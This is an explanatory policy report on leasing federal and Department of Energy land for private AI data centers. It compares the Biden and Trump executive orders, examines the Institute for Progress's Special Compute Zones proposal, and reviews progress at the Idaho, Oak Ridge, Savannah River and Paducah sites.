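# Should federal land and Department of Energy sites host private AI data centers?

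## Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centers at federal sites

Since January 2025, the US government has offered federal land to private companies that want to build data centers for artificial intelligence. Much of that land belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the national laboratories and the old nuclear weapons and uranium sites. President Biden made the first offer in an executive order signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. President Trump revoked it that July, and his own order kept the offer of land but dropped almost every condition on the tenant.

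### Power, land and permits

A data center is a building or campus full of computers. AI data centers are used mainly for training, in which a company builds a model from data, and inference, in which the finished model answers users. Both take a great deal of electricity at all hours. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt, so a 100-megawatt data center uses about as much as 80,000 homes. The largest projects are planned to use a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. DOE estimated in late 2024 that data centers could take up to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, according to a wire story on the public broadcaster KRWG (2025).

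A site for such a project has to be large, fairly flat and close to high-voltage lines. The developer then needs interconnection, meaning the approval and equipment to join the grid. The grid operator studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new load, and somebody has to build what is missing, often with transformers that take a long time to arrive. Gas turbines and backup generators need air permits, and filling a wetland can require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Any of these steps can delay a company that already has the money and chips it needs.

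Federal land helps with some of this. DOE's sites are secure, they have or could get power infrastructure, and in some places the department has already done part of the preparation. For example, it has studied the ground for new reactors at Idaho National Laboratory, according to its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025). The usual contract is a ground lease, in which the tenant rents the land long-term and builds and owns the buildings, while the government keeps the land and collects rent. In the version the U.S. Army describes in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, the companies finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the data centers, at no upfront cost to taxpayers.

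Federal land also brings a legal burden that private land may not. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their own major decisions. According to *Federal environmental review and wetlands for AI data center sites*, from the anonymous Compute Law Blog, a data center triggers NEPA only if the project needs a federal permit, uses federal land or takes enough federal money. A developer who buys a private field, stays out of wetlands and takes no federal money may never be subject to NEPA, but one who leases land from DOE will be, because granting the lease is itself a federal decision.

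That burden depends on the type of review. A full environmental impact statement takes the longest, and an environmental assessment is shorter. A categorical exclusion is the quickest because it covers a class of actions that typically have no significant effect and so need neither document. The agency must still check for unusual circumstances such as endangered species, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM takes steps to accelerate geothermal energy development*. Federal land therefore saves time only if a good grid connection, earlier site studies or a quick review outweigh the extra step.

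### What Biden told the agencies to do

Biden's Executive Order 14141 appeared in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It covered "frontier" AI data centers, defined as those a company could use to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or beat the state of the art at the time, in either performance or the computing power used to develop it. This standard would have risen as the field advanced. The Biden White House spoke of "gigawatt-scale" centers when it announced the order, but the order set no minimum size.

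The Secretaries of Defense and Energy had the same job, on this timetable:

- **February 28, 2025:** each names at least three sites, if possible, for a data center and the clean power plants to serve it.
- **March 31:** they open competitive solicitations (formal calls for proposals), which close within 30 days.
- **June 30:** they announce the winners and finish the framework for leases.
- **End of 2025:** agencies issue all construction permits, if the law allows it that fast.
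- **January 1, 2026:** target for the start of construction.
- **December 31, 2027:** target for operation at full capacity.

Thirty days is very little time to plan a multibillion-dollar project. Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called the timeline "clear, if ambitious" but urged Trump to keep the order.

The secretaries were to favor sites close to transmission lines and to communities that wanted a data center. They were also to favor sites with healthy air, including a cancer risk from air pollution no higher than the national average. The order listed 16 unweighted criteria for choosing developers, including financing, construction experience, the skill of the AI staff, water efficiency and the effect on other customers' electricity bills. The secretaries had to consult the Attorney General about competition in the AI industry. They were also to select at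 least one group of small or medium-sized organizations that applied together, if any such group qualified.

### The conditions on the tenant

The order's most demanding condition concerned power. The tenant had to procure *new* clean generation that the grid could deliver to the data center and that matched its consumption hour by hour. Many companies that claim to run on clean electricity use a looser standard, buying as much of it over a year as they use.

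Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, and its owner signs a contract with a new solar farm that produces 300 megawatts for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen. The farm also produces 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, so it matches all of the data center's use on a daily count but only a third on an hourly count. In each sunny hour the data center can use only 100 of the 300 megawatts, which makes 800 matched megawatt-hours a day. During the sixteen dark hours it takes the other 1,600 from whatever other plants are running.

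A battery could store the surplus for use at night. If it lost 15% of the energy, the owner would have to put in about 1,880 megawatt-hours to get 1,600 out, and the solar farm would have to grow to about 335 megawatts, assuming a cloudless day. A geothermal or nuclear plant running steadily at 100 megawatts would meet the test without a battery.

The order counted nuclear and geothermal power as clean, along with solar, wind, hydropower and fossil plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. But the data centers were due to open by the end of 2027, and a new reactor takes much longer to build. A separate clause on nuclear power for AI had a 2035 horizon. The first tenants would therefore have depended on solar or wind with storage, plus whatever geothermal power they could find. As a partial answer, the order steered the departments toward sites near planned power plants that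 already had a grid agreement but no buyer. It also told DOE to collect data on spare room in the grid connections of existing plants. Even so, the 2027 deadline made it harder to match clean power to demand every hour.

The order required tenants to pay for the data center, its power supply, new transmission lines, the agencies' environmental reviews and eventual dismantling, as well as rent at fair market value. They also had to cover costs that fell on grid companies outside the contract. The aim was to protect ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated prices, since a utility may otherwise spread the cost of a new line over all its customers. A federal lease cannot set those prices, which are mostly a matter for state commissions, and the order could offer the commissions only technical help. Biden also asked agencies with lending powers to look into loans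 for these projects and allowed DOE to buy scarce transformers and resell them, so the White House's description of the plan as "all at private expense" was not quite accurate.

In its publicity, the White House listed prevailing wages and good labor relations among the obligations in the lease. But the order as published in the Federal Register makes them one of the 16 criteria for picking a winner and does not include them in the required lease terms. A developer with a poor labor plan could have made up for it elsewhere in its bid.

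The order required tenants to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These standards covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which a thief could copy. Tenants also had to report who was investing in the site, and the secretaries could limit any investor's role on national security grounds. The Institute for Progress later based its proposal for Special Compute Zones on a similar exchange, with the government providing help in return for security.

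The order also required owners and operators to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, then an office of the Commerce Department, to cooperate in research on the models at the site and in testing them for national security and other serious risks. This duty covered any model a tenant trained, ran or stored there. But the order set no pass mark and no consequences for a model that tested badly, and it gave the institute no power to delay one.

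The order also required tenants to plan how to offer spare computing power to startups, to buy an appropriate share of American-made chips or help qualify them, and to give the government access to their models for national security work on terms no worse than market rates.

The secretaries were to require all these terms only as far as their legal powers, national security or the public interest allowed, and the order gave outsiders no right to sue if the secretaries failed to impose them. Every deadline fell after Biden had left office, so the strength of the conditions would have depended on Trump's appointees.

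### What happened before the revocation

For a while Trump seemed likely to keep the order. He repealed Biden's main AI order on his first day back but said he would like federal lands opened for data centers, as Shivaram reported in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025).

In January 2025, the Bureau of Land Management finished one categorical exclusion for confirming underground geothermal heat sources and proposed another for geothermal exploration. It linked both to the goals of Biden's order. When the bureau later finished the second exclusion, it credited Trump's energy orders instead.

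The Department of Energy's main step came in April, when it issued a request for information that listed 16 possible sites and asked companies what they would need to build there. The department said the request was not a solicitation. Biden's deadline for opening the competition had passed a few days earlier. The request kept his target dates, with construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. It also raised the possibility that tenants would pay all construction and grid costs. It cited an AI order that Trump had signed on January 23 rather than relying on Biden's. The trade publication Utility Dive noted that the request, unlike Biden's order, did not specify clean energy.

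By then the program was running on Trump's authority. In May he signed an order on nuclear technology that could have led to a first DOE data center site within 90 days, according to ExchangeMonitor's *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025). DOE was still choosing sites on June 30, Biden's deadline for naming winners, and his conditions were never tested on an actual tenant. DOE announced four sites on July 24, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order, as Nuclear News reported in *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025). The Air Force released its solicitation on October 15, and its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* cites only Trump's orders as the reason.

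### The two orders compared

Trump revoked Biden's order in a single sentence of Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), said that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The climate claim is fair, but the DEI claim is hard to support from the text, which has labor standards, help for small firms and consultation with Tribes but no diversity requirement of its own.

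| | Order 14141 (Biden) | Order 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects | Centers able to develop state-of-the-art models | AI centers above 100 megawatts of new load; also power, chip and equipment projects that meet a size, spending or security test, or that a cabinet secretary designates |
| Timetable | Dates from site choice to full operation | No dates for leasing or construction |
| Choice of tenant | Competition on 16 criteria, with a place for smaller firms | Competition on military land; on DOE and Interior land, consultation with industry and the Commerce Department |
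| Power | New, clean, matched by the hour | No clean-power rule; the equipment it covers includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal |
| Costs | Tenant pays all, including market rent | No such clause |
| Labor standards | A factor in selection | None |
| Security | Federal standards and checks on investors | No general duty on tenants; security considerations apply on military bases |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
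| Federal money | Agencies to look into loans | Commerce to launch a program of financial support |
| Environmental review | One broad review, then site reviews; new exclusions | New exclusions; a presumption that takes many subsidized projects out of NEPA |

Apart from clean power, the largest change is who pays. Trump told the Commerce Secretary to set up financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (government promises to buy what a project produces). A data center qualifies based on its electricity load alone. A factory or power project can qualify if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. The order set no amount for the support, and an executive order cannot appropriate money, so the support's value depended on funds and programs that agencies already had or that Congress would add.

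Biden and Trump differed less on permits than their language suggests. Both wanted more categorical exclusions, and both used FAST-41, a federal process that puts large projects on a public permitting schedule. Trump went further on federal funding. His order presumes that financial help covering less than half of a project's cost does not give an agency enough control to trigger NEPA. A $10 billion data center on private land could therefore take $4.9 billion in federal loans and probably avoid a review if it needed no federal permit. The presumption does not help a tenant on federal land, because the lease is still a federal decision. That tenant would need an exclusion, and Trump's order reserves new ones for actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment. A gigawatt campus with its own power plant may not fit that description.

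Short deadlines did not guarantee results either. The Environmental Protection Agency missed its 180-day deadline to issue guidance on reusing polluted land for these projects, as Borst reported in *EPA overdue on plan to use polluted land for data centers* (2026).

Trump's order still lets agencies write the conditions it omits into their leases, and federal law requires some of those conditions for military land. In its solicitation, the Air Force asked for at least fair market value, plus a one-time payment of about $250,000 for administrative costs, according to Breaking Defense. It also required bidders to have completed at least three AI data centers of more than 100 megawatts each within the past three years. Few, if any, of the small firms for which Biden's order reserved a place could meet that requirement.

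## The Institute for Progress proposal: faster permits in return for security

In his order, Biden asked tenants for clean power, market rent, security and help with model testing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wanted the government to ask mainly for security. It made the case in a three-part series, "Compute in America", completed in early 2025. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on how to build an AI data center, and Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the second. Fist and Datta then argued publicly for the third, a policy playbook.

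The playbook proposes "Special Compute Zones", regions where the federal government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts and, in return, require strong protection against theft and sabotage. A cluster is a group of connected computers that can work on one job, such as training a model. The largest cluster in early 2025 was about one-fiftieth of that size.

### The argument

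The case rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clusters of 5 gigawatts or more are coming. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 with about 30 megawatts, and a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI called for as much as 5 gigawatts by 2028.
2. Slow permits and scarce equipment may push these clusters abroad. A new American transmission line takes ten years on average, and the turbine maker GE Vernova had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Gulf states, meanwhile, were offering cheap power and state money.
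3. AI companies underinvest in protecting their models from theft, because they are racing each other and security slows them down.
4. Faster access to power is the most valuable thing the government can offer these companies, so it should trade speed for security.

The second premise is the weakest. The institute itself lists good reasons for companies to stay, including American engineers, better protection from spies and export controls that limit the chips they can use overseas. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* found that the US industry had so far obtained enough electricity, though expansion could become harder. If companies would build in the United States anyway, the government still has a reason to want the clusters secure, but less reason to help companies build them quickly.

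### How the tools would work

An "AI data center czar" would first lead a review of land held by DOE and other agencies. The zones could also include private land, retiring coal plants and places with nuclear power. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist explained that focusing on a few regions means fewer parties have to agree and projects can share the cost of electricity infrastructure. The playbook's example of a reused site is Hanford in Washington State, where the government once made plutonium. DOE leases part of the site to Energy Northwest, which runs a nuclear plant there, and Amazon is reportedly backing small reactors nearby.

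The Institute for Progress also proposes new categorical exclusions from NEPA, partly to release federal loans sooner. A company developing a new reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing before DOE can pay out any of a loan, because the environmental review has to finish first. The exclusions would cover early work that does little or no physical harm, such as design and buying parts, so DOE could pay in stages as the project met milestones. This could save a lot of time. Federal auditors reported that full impact statements finished in 2012 had taken 4.6 years on average, while an exclusion at DOE typically took a day or two.

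The loans would come from DOE's Loan Programs Office, which can also finance the reuse of old energy sites under its Section 1706 program. Owners planned to retire 74 coal plants by the end of 2029, with a combined capacity of 35 gigawatts, in theory enough to supply seven clusters of the minimum size. The institute accepts that keeping the plants open would be highly polluting. Datta (2025), in *Compute in America*, a talk with the same title as the series, suggested using the loans to convert such plants to other energy sources, including natural gas, because they already have transmission lines.

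For the longer term, Fist and Datta were most hopeful about enhanced geothermal power, in which a company fractures hot rock and pumps water through it. Three wells yield about 10 megawatts, so a 5-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,500 wells. They noted that oil and gas companies had drilled far more than that in each major shale region over five years, but nobody had shown that enhanced geothermal worked at that scale.

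The last tool is the Defense Production Act. Under Title I, the president can make suppliers fill certain orders first, and the institute would use this for turbines, transformers and switchgear. That changes who gets the equipment without increasing the supply. If a factory makes 100 turbines a year and data centers claim 40, everyone else shares the remaining 60, including utilities that serve ordinary ratepayers. Title III could help with the shortage itself, because it allows loans and purchase commitments that expand production.

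Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Fist and Datta for ChinaTalk's *Energy*, asked what would stop a president from giving all the turbines to a political ally. Datta replied that Congress was due to renew the act and could add safeguards when it did.

### What companies would owe in return

The Institute for Progress calls weak security a market failure. A company that loses a model to Chinese state hackers bears only part of the damage, because the thieves can run the copy fairly cheaply and use it against the whole country. But a company that spends enough to stop them may fall behind rivals that don't. Requiring every company to make the same investment would remove that disadvantage. Most companies also lack the expertise to stop the best attackers without help from the intelligence agencies. The proposal cites *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the think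 tank RAND, which concluded that companies were not on course to invest nearly enough.

The builders, operators and users of a cluster would have to meet existing federal standards, including the highest level of the Pentagon's security certification for contractors and the strictest baseline for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data. The institute admits that these standards do not fully protect an AI data center from the most sophisticated attackers, so it wants the government to help design the buildings, screen staff, track equipment shipments and stage its own attacks on the clusters to find their weak points.

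In its 2025 advice on the White House's AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress also asked the Defense Department to build a pilot cluster at "Security Level 4". A cluster at that level on RAND's scale could withstand routine attacks from the most capable states. No AI training center had reached it. The Institute for Progress later published an essay calling for a rapid national effort to reach Level 5, the highest.

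Fist told ChinaTalk that even with good security, the models would probably be stolen eventually, but that a delay would let American companies use them first for research and cyber defense. Schneider doubted the plan for screening staff. He said that American labs depend on Chinese researchers and that counterintelligence checks on every AI graduate would ruin the field.

### The Foundation for American Innovation's version

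Another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, had proposed leasing federal land for AI a month before Biden signed his order. Its *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) recommended competitive leases, with stricter security than at ordinary data centers. In March 2025 its *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) adopted the name Special Compute Zones. It recommended that Trump replace Biden's order with a similar one that set up the zones on federal land and dropped the clean energy and carbon capture rules.

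The two groups had similar positions on power, and IFP also objected to the clean-power rule because it thought gas had to supply much of the electricity in the near term. They differed more on environmental law. IFP's proposed exclusions would leave the Clean Water Act and similar laws in force, while the foundation wanted national security exemptions from the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act as well. The foundation also did not make security a condition of entry to a zone. Its separate security proposals included voluntary standards and a requirement that leading developers disclose information to the government.

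### Does federal land save time?

Fist and Datta criticized Biden's order for opening federal land without dealing with the NEPA reviews this would trigger. Their own zones would face the same problem wherever they used federal land. Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House work on Biden's order, told ChinaTalk that federal sites avoid many state and local land-use permits but need extra federal ones.

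Whether that trade is worth making depends on where the project is. Local moratoria and zoning conditions can delay a project considerably, according to *Permitting the AI Buildout*, a note to developers from the law firm Holland & Hart. Federal land may therefore be faster where the county opposes a project, but private land that needs no federal permit is probably faster where the county wants it. Developers on federal land may also still need state permits, since states issue many air and water permits under powers delegated by the federal government.

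IFP proposes shortening the federal review and making it harder to challenge. Datta argues that reviews take so long because agencies try to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that the lawsuits then add more delay. His example is the Cardinal Hickory transmission line, which entered the regulatory process in 2014 and won its first approvals in 2019 and 2020, but litigation kept it under construction until 2024. Heatmap's *Permitting on Federal Land Has Long Been a Headache* reports that Breakthrough Institute researchers who reviewed ten years of NEPA cases also found many energy projects tied up in court.

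To limit lawsuits, the Institute for Progress suggests using emergency review procedures, secrecy rules that would keep documents from opponents, and a clause in the Defense Production Act that might let agencies waive NEPA altogether. It acknowledges that the waiver would break with current practice. Datta told ChinaTalk that the aim was to streamline procedure, not to escape environmental rules. But the playbook goes beyond streamlining. It also proposes using a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act, and says the government could override state environmental rules and local zoning if necessary.

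These shortcuts could backfire because, as Della Rocca warned, a weak legal case invites lawsuits, and an injunction can stop a project before construction starts. IFP relies on the Supreme Court case *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* to argue that judges will be lenient with national security projects. But that case was about a site where the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it stored nuclear weapons. A company that has announced its data center in a press release would find it hard to claim the same secrecy. The emergency and secrecy provisions also came from White House regulations that the Trump administration soon rescinded, although agencies kept their own NEPA rules.

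The early results are modest. The Bureau of Land Management approved its first AI data center on June 26, 2026, eleven months after Trump's order, according to *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), a critical piece from the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group. Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, concluded that control of a federal site removes one bottleneck, but a project still needs leasing, review, power, financing and construction.

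### Could the government enforce the bargain?

Fist and Datta's best precedent is the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories. Companies that take the money must limit certain expansion in countries such as China and show how they will protect sensitive technology. The Commerce Department can demand reports and take the money back if a company breaks the terms. That remedy works for a grant or a loan but less well for a fast permit, because the government cannot take back the time a company has already saved. The government could threaten to end a company's lease on federal land, but the threat would be hard to believe if officials had declared the cluster vital to national defense.

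The contract would also need a clear standard to enforce. The institute itself considers the existing standards inadequate, and nobody had yet built a training center to Level 4. A workable lease would have to specify who tests the site, how often, and what happens if it fails. The playbook proposes a federal team of hackers to do the testing but sets no penalty for failure.

Another gap is that a company could train a model inside a secure zone and then copy it to an ordinary data center to serve customers. Fist replies that companies will probably use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, so there will be fewer places to defend at first. That helps only until the company releases the model.

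Companies also have little reason to join the bargain if they can get fast permits without accepting the security terms. Trump's July 2025 order weakened the offer by promising faster permits to many projects while putting no general security requirement on tenants.

### Why help companies that can pay?

The Institute for Progress says computing companies can afford to invest heavily in energy, and its own figures make federal aid harder to justify. It puts the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per AI chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity for that chip costs about $550 a year. Doubling the price of power would raise the total annual cost by less than 5%.

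The institute replies that the obstacle is risk. Microsoft agreed to pay above-market prices for 20 years of power from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but that plant uses proven technology. Nobody knows the final cost of a new type of plant, and even a generous contract to buy its power may not persuade investors to build it. NuScale, a reactor company, had to raise its proposed price by half, and its customers in Utah withdrew. AI chips also last only about four years, while a gas plant can take closer to 20 to pay for itself, so a technology company may not want to commit to one.

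Datta went further in his talk, saying that paying for power plants up front would "just blow their costs up". That is hard to reconcile with his estimate in the same talk that energy is less than 10% of a data center's total cost. Amazon has already invested $500 million in the reactor company X-energy, and the institute wants others to make similar investments.

Some forms of federal aid are easier to justify than others. Companies cannot buy a faster federal permit, so their wealth is no reason to refuse them one. Federal loans for a first geothermal or reactor project could also benefit later builders. A subsidized gas plant for one rich customer is much harder to defend. The AI Now Institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* opposes even offering land, arguing that the AI boom has shown no clear public benefit.

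### Which parts of DOE's program IFP supported

IFP's later statements support DOE's general approach but do not endorse particular sites. Its advice on the AI Action Plan again called for zones on federal land, and for DOE loans and exclusions on land that earlier projects had disturbed. Datta's talk, published on May 31, 2025, came after DOE had listed its 16 possible sites. He supported making federal land available with lighter reviews, subject to security conditions. The only federal land he singled out was in the West, where he wanted the Bureau of Land Management to open more land to geothermal power. Neither statement mentions Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah or Savannah River, the four sites DOE chose that July.

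Scale is another difference. According to the Center for Western Priorities, the campus a developer has proposed at Paducah would use 1.8 gigawatts, a little over a third of the minimum for a Special Compute Zone.

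## How DOE chose Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, and what followed

DOE published a list of 16 candidate data center sites on April 3, 2025, and chose four on July 24: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a closed uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. Finding tenants has taken much longer. By December 2026 DOE had chosen developers for Paducah and Savannah River, but neither site appears to have a signed lease.

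### From sixteen sites to four

DOE wanted places where companies could build data centers and new power plants side by side, according to its *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). The 16 sites included several national laboratories. The Associated Press story on KRWG named Los Alamos and Sandia, both based in New Mexico, as potential sites. DOE chose neither in July, though it was still evaluating other sites for later solicitations.

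DOE gave little explanation for choosing these four sites. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), it described them as well suited to large data centers and new power plants, and said that companies' answers to its April request had helped it decide. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the four "uniquely positioned" to host data centers, the same words DOE had used in April about all 16 sites. DOE published no scores or ranking with the announcement and did not explain why it had passed over the other 12.

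DOE's later choices make its reasoning harder to follow. The Portsmouth site in Ohio was not one of the four selected sites, but DOE announced a very large project there in March 2026, and by August it was giving Portsmouth priority over Oak Ridge.

### What DOE asked of tenants

Different DOE offices ran the solicitations, and there was no single standard contract. Idaho's came first, on September 8, 2025, and offered about 44,000 acres. Applicants had to pay for their projects, build and run them, and dismantle them at the end, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). They also had to secure interconnection agreements for any new power plants and storage. DOE would judge applicants on the readiness of their technology, their finances and their plans for getting permits. Applicants had the same basic duties at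 Oak Ridge and Savannah River, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

The law firm Holland & Knight described the Idaho terms in more detail. As McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, explained, DOE expected the lease to run in three periods:

- **Development, 6 to 18 months:** the tenant gets permits and financing, finishes the design and orders equipment that takes a long time to arrive.
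- **Construction, 1 to 2 years.**
- **Operation, 10 years or more:** renewal is possible after a formal review.

The tenant would then dismantle the buildings and restore the land over a further period the two sides would negotiate. If the tenant has run out of money by then, the government could have to pay for this work unless the final lease requires a bond or some other guarantee.

Applicants would pay rent mainly in cash, but they could also offer contributions in kind or propose to supply DOE with computing power. Such offers could be useful to a laboratory, but they would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the government was getting a fair price.

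DOE offered no money through the solicitation and wanted projects that would be commercially viable without DOE funding. But it encouraged applicants to approach its Loan Programs Office, the lender that the Institute for Progress wanted to use for its zones. A project "solely funded" by its developer, in DOE's phrase, could therefore still be financed partly with federal loans.

The rules on power were looser than Biden's. DOE favored projects that combined a data center with new nuclear power but did not require the combination. It also allowed a company to open the data center first and add dedicated generation later, which gets the computers running sooner. Until the power plant opens, though, the campus needs electricity from elsewhere.

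DOE listed "secure" infrastructure among its objectives, but the terms that McDonald and colleagues summarized include no duty to protect model weights or let the government test models, both of which Biden's order had required. DOE could still add these duties when it negotiates a lease. Any agreement at Savannah River will have to pass safety and security evaluations, though DOE has not specified whether these cover the AI models or only the surrounding nuclear site. The Paducah and Savannah River announcements do not name an AI company that would use the computers, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whose models would need protection.

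### Where the four sites stand

Bazilian and Owens judged that control of a federal site removes only one bottleneck, and experience at the four sites supports this. DOE's selection only gives a company the chance to negotiate. The company still needs a lease to get the land, and then permits and utility approvals before it can build and connect.

| Site | Developer selected | Lease | Permits and approvals | Construction |
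|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | None named | None | None reported | None |
| Oak Ridge | None; DOE turned down the proposals for now | None | None reported | None |
| Savannah River | Amentum, July 2026 | Under negotiation when last reported | Still needed | None reported |
| Paducah | Brookfield and NextEra, July 2026 | Under negotiation when last reported | Power contract needed state approval in July | None reported |

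**Idaho.** DOE expected to announce its choice of developer on December 19, 2025. A year later, it does not appear to have named any, and it has given no public reason for the delay. The solicitation allowed further applications after the first deadline, so the offer may still be open. On DOE's own schedule, development and construction together take between 18 months and three and a half years. A company that signed a lease in December 2025 could have opened between mid-2027 and mid-2029. A company that signs in December 2026 would open between mid-2028 and mid-2030, after the end-2027 target in DOE's original request.

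**Oak Ridge.** DOE offered 95 acres near Oak Ridge National Laboratory and 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park. More than half of the second parcel lies within the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, where the K-25 complex enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Companies submitted proposals before the December 1, 2025 deadline. In August 2026, DOE spokesman Ben Williams told Pounds that the department was turning the proposals down for now to concentrate on completing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

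Williams gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. He described all three sites as well suited to AI and power generation because of their land, water and transmission lines, which does not explain why Oak Ridge came last. Size may have been a factor. The two Oak Ridge parcels total 245 acres, while the Paducah developers have set aside 600 acres for the data center alone. Both surrounding counties have also adopted moratoria on data centers, but these do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge.

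The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, ran the Savannah River competition. It offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres and asked for proposals by December 5, 2025. More than seven months later, it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of generation on site (NNSA, 2026). NNSA said the selection was not a final lease award.

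The power would come from natural gas at first and nuclear energy later. NNSA did not announce when the switch would happen, what type of reactor would be used or how much power each source would supply. Gas plants can run for decades, so without a deadline in the lease, gas could easily become the permanent supply. The plan has a comfortable margin on paper, since 2 gigawatts of plants could cover a constant 1-gigawatt load while running at half their capacity on average. The margin would be smaller if the 2 gigawatts include both the gas plants and the reactors meant to replace them.

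In December 2026, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) still described the Savannah River site only as a "future home for data centers". DOE's project is one of 12 along the river, which together would need an estimated 6.3 gigawatts. Local environmental groups are worried about the water that the projects' power plants would use.

### The Paducah project

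Paducah has the most detailed plan of the four. DOE asked for offers in November 2025 and announced its partners on July 29, 2026. The investment firm Brookfield would finance, build and run the data center. The energy company NextEra would build and own 2 gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. Two local cooperatives, Big Rivers Electric Corporation and Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative, would deliver the power. The partners expect about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

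The old Paducah plant closed in 2013 but still has transmission capacity, water pipes, fiber-optic connections and roads, which Brookfield expects to save considerable time. NextEra still plans to upgrade the transmission lines. DOE expects to finish cleaning up the site in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The work includes demolishing buildings and treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater. On that schedule, a data center that opened in 2028 would operate beside the cleanup for 37 years.

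DOE puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. Brookfield's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* describes Paducah as a $100 billion project, but in the same release Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, calls the site "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure". That could mean the $100 billion covers a wider program that only starts with Paducah.

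The completion date also varies. DOE expects construction to finish in 2031 and Brookfield in 2032. A more detailed schedule appears in the Paducah American Energy Hub's *PAEH Fact Sheet* (2026), published by the project partners:

| Part of the project | Planned size | Earliest opening |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | Up to 1.8 GW | 2028 |
| Batteries | 2.6 GW | 2028 |
| Gas plants | Up to 2 GW | 2032 |

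All of this still depends on the contracts. Brookfield acknowledged in July that the partners still had to negotiate and sign the final documents, and DOE was still working on the lease in late August. The Kentucky Public Service Commission, which regulates the two cooperatives, also had to approve the agreement to supply the campus with power.

### Would Paducah produce surplus power?

The Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) that the project's "generation and storage capacity" would exceed the needs of the campus, so that excess electricity could flow to the regional grid and lower bills. It linked this promise to the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data center companies pay for their own power.

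Batteries only store electricity, so only the gas plants can create a surplus. But DOE counts storage alongside generation, and Brookfield even calls the combined 2 gigawatts of gas and 2.6 gigawatts of batteries "dedicated generation resources".

If the campus drew a constant 1.8 gigawatts all year, the 2 gigawatts of gas plants would have to average 90% of their maximum output to generate as much electricity as it used. That is a demanding average, because plants stop for maintenance and sometimes break down. Even if they could run at full output all year, the surplus would be only 200 megawatts.

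The answer also depends on whether the campus would use all 1.8 gigawatts. Brookfield describes that figure as "utility capacity" and puts the computing capacity at just over 1.2 gigawatts. So 1.8 gigawatts seems to be the most the whole campus could draw, including cooling and electrical losses. Cooling and losses would have to add 50% to the computers' own use to explain the whole difference, which is a lot for a new data center, so some of it is probably spare capacity. If they add 25% instead, the campus would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, and the gas plants would break even at 75%.

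| Average output of the gas plants | Balance if the campus draws 1.8 GW | Balance if it draws 1.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 MW surplus | 500 MW surplus |
| 90% | None | 300 MW surplus |
| 85% | 100 MW shortfall | 200 MW surplus |
| 75% | 300 MW shortfall | None |
| 60% | 600 MW shortfall | 300 MW shortfall |

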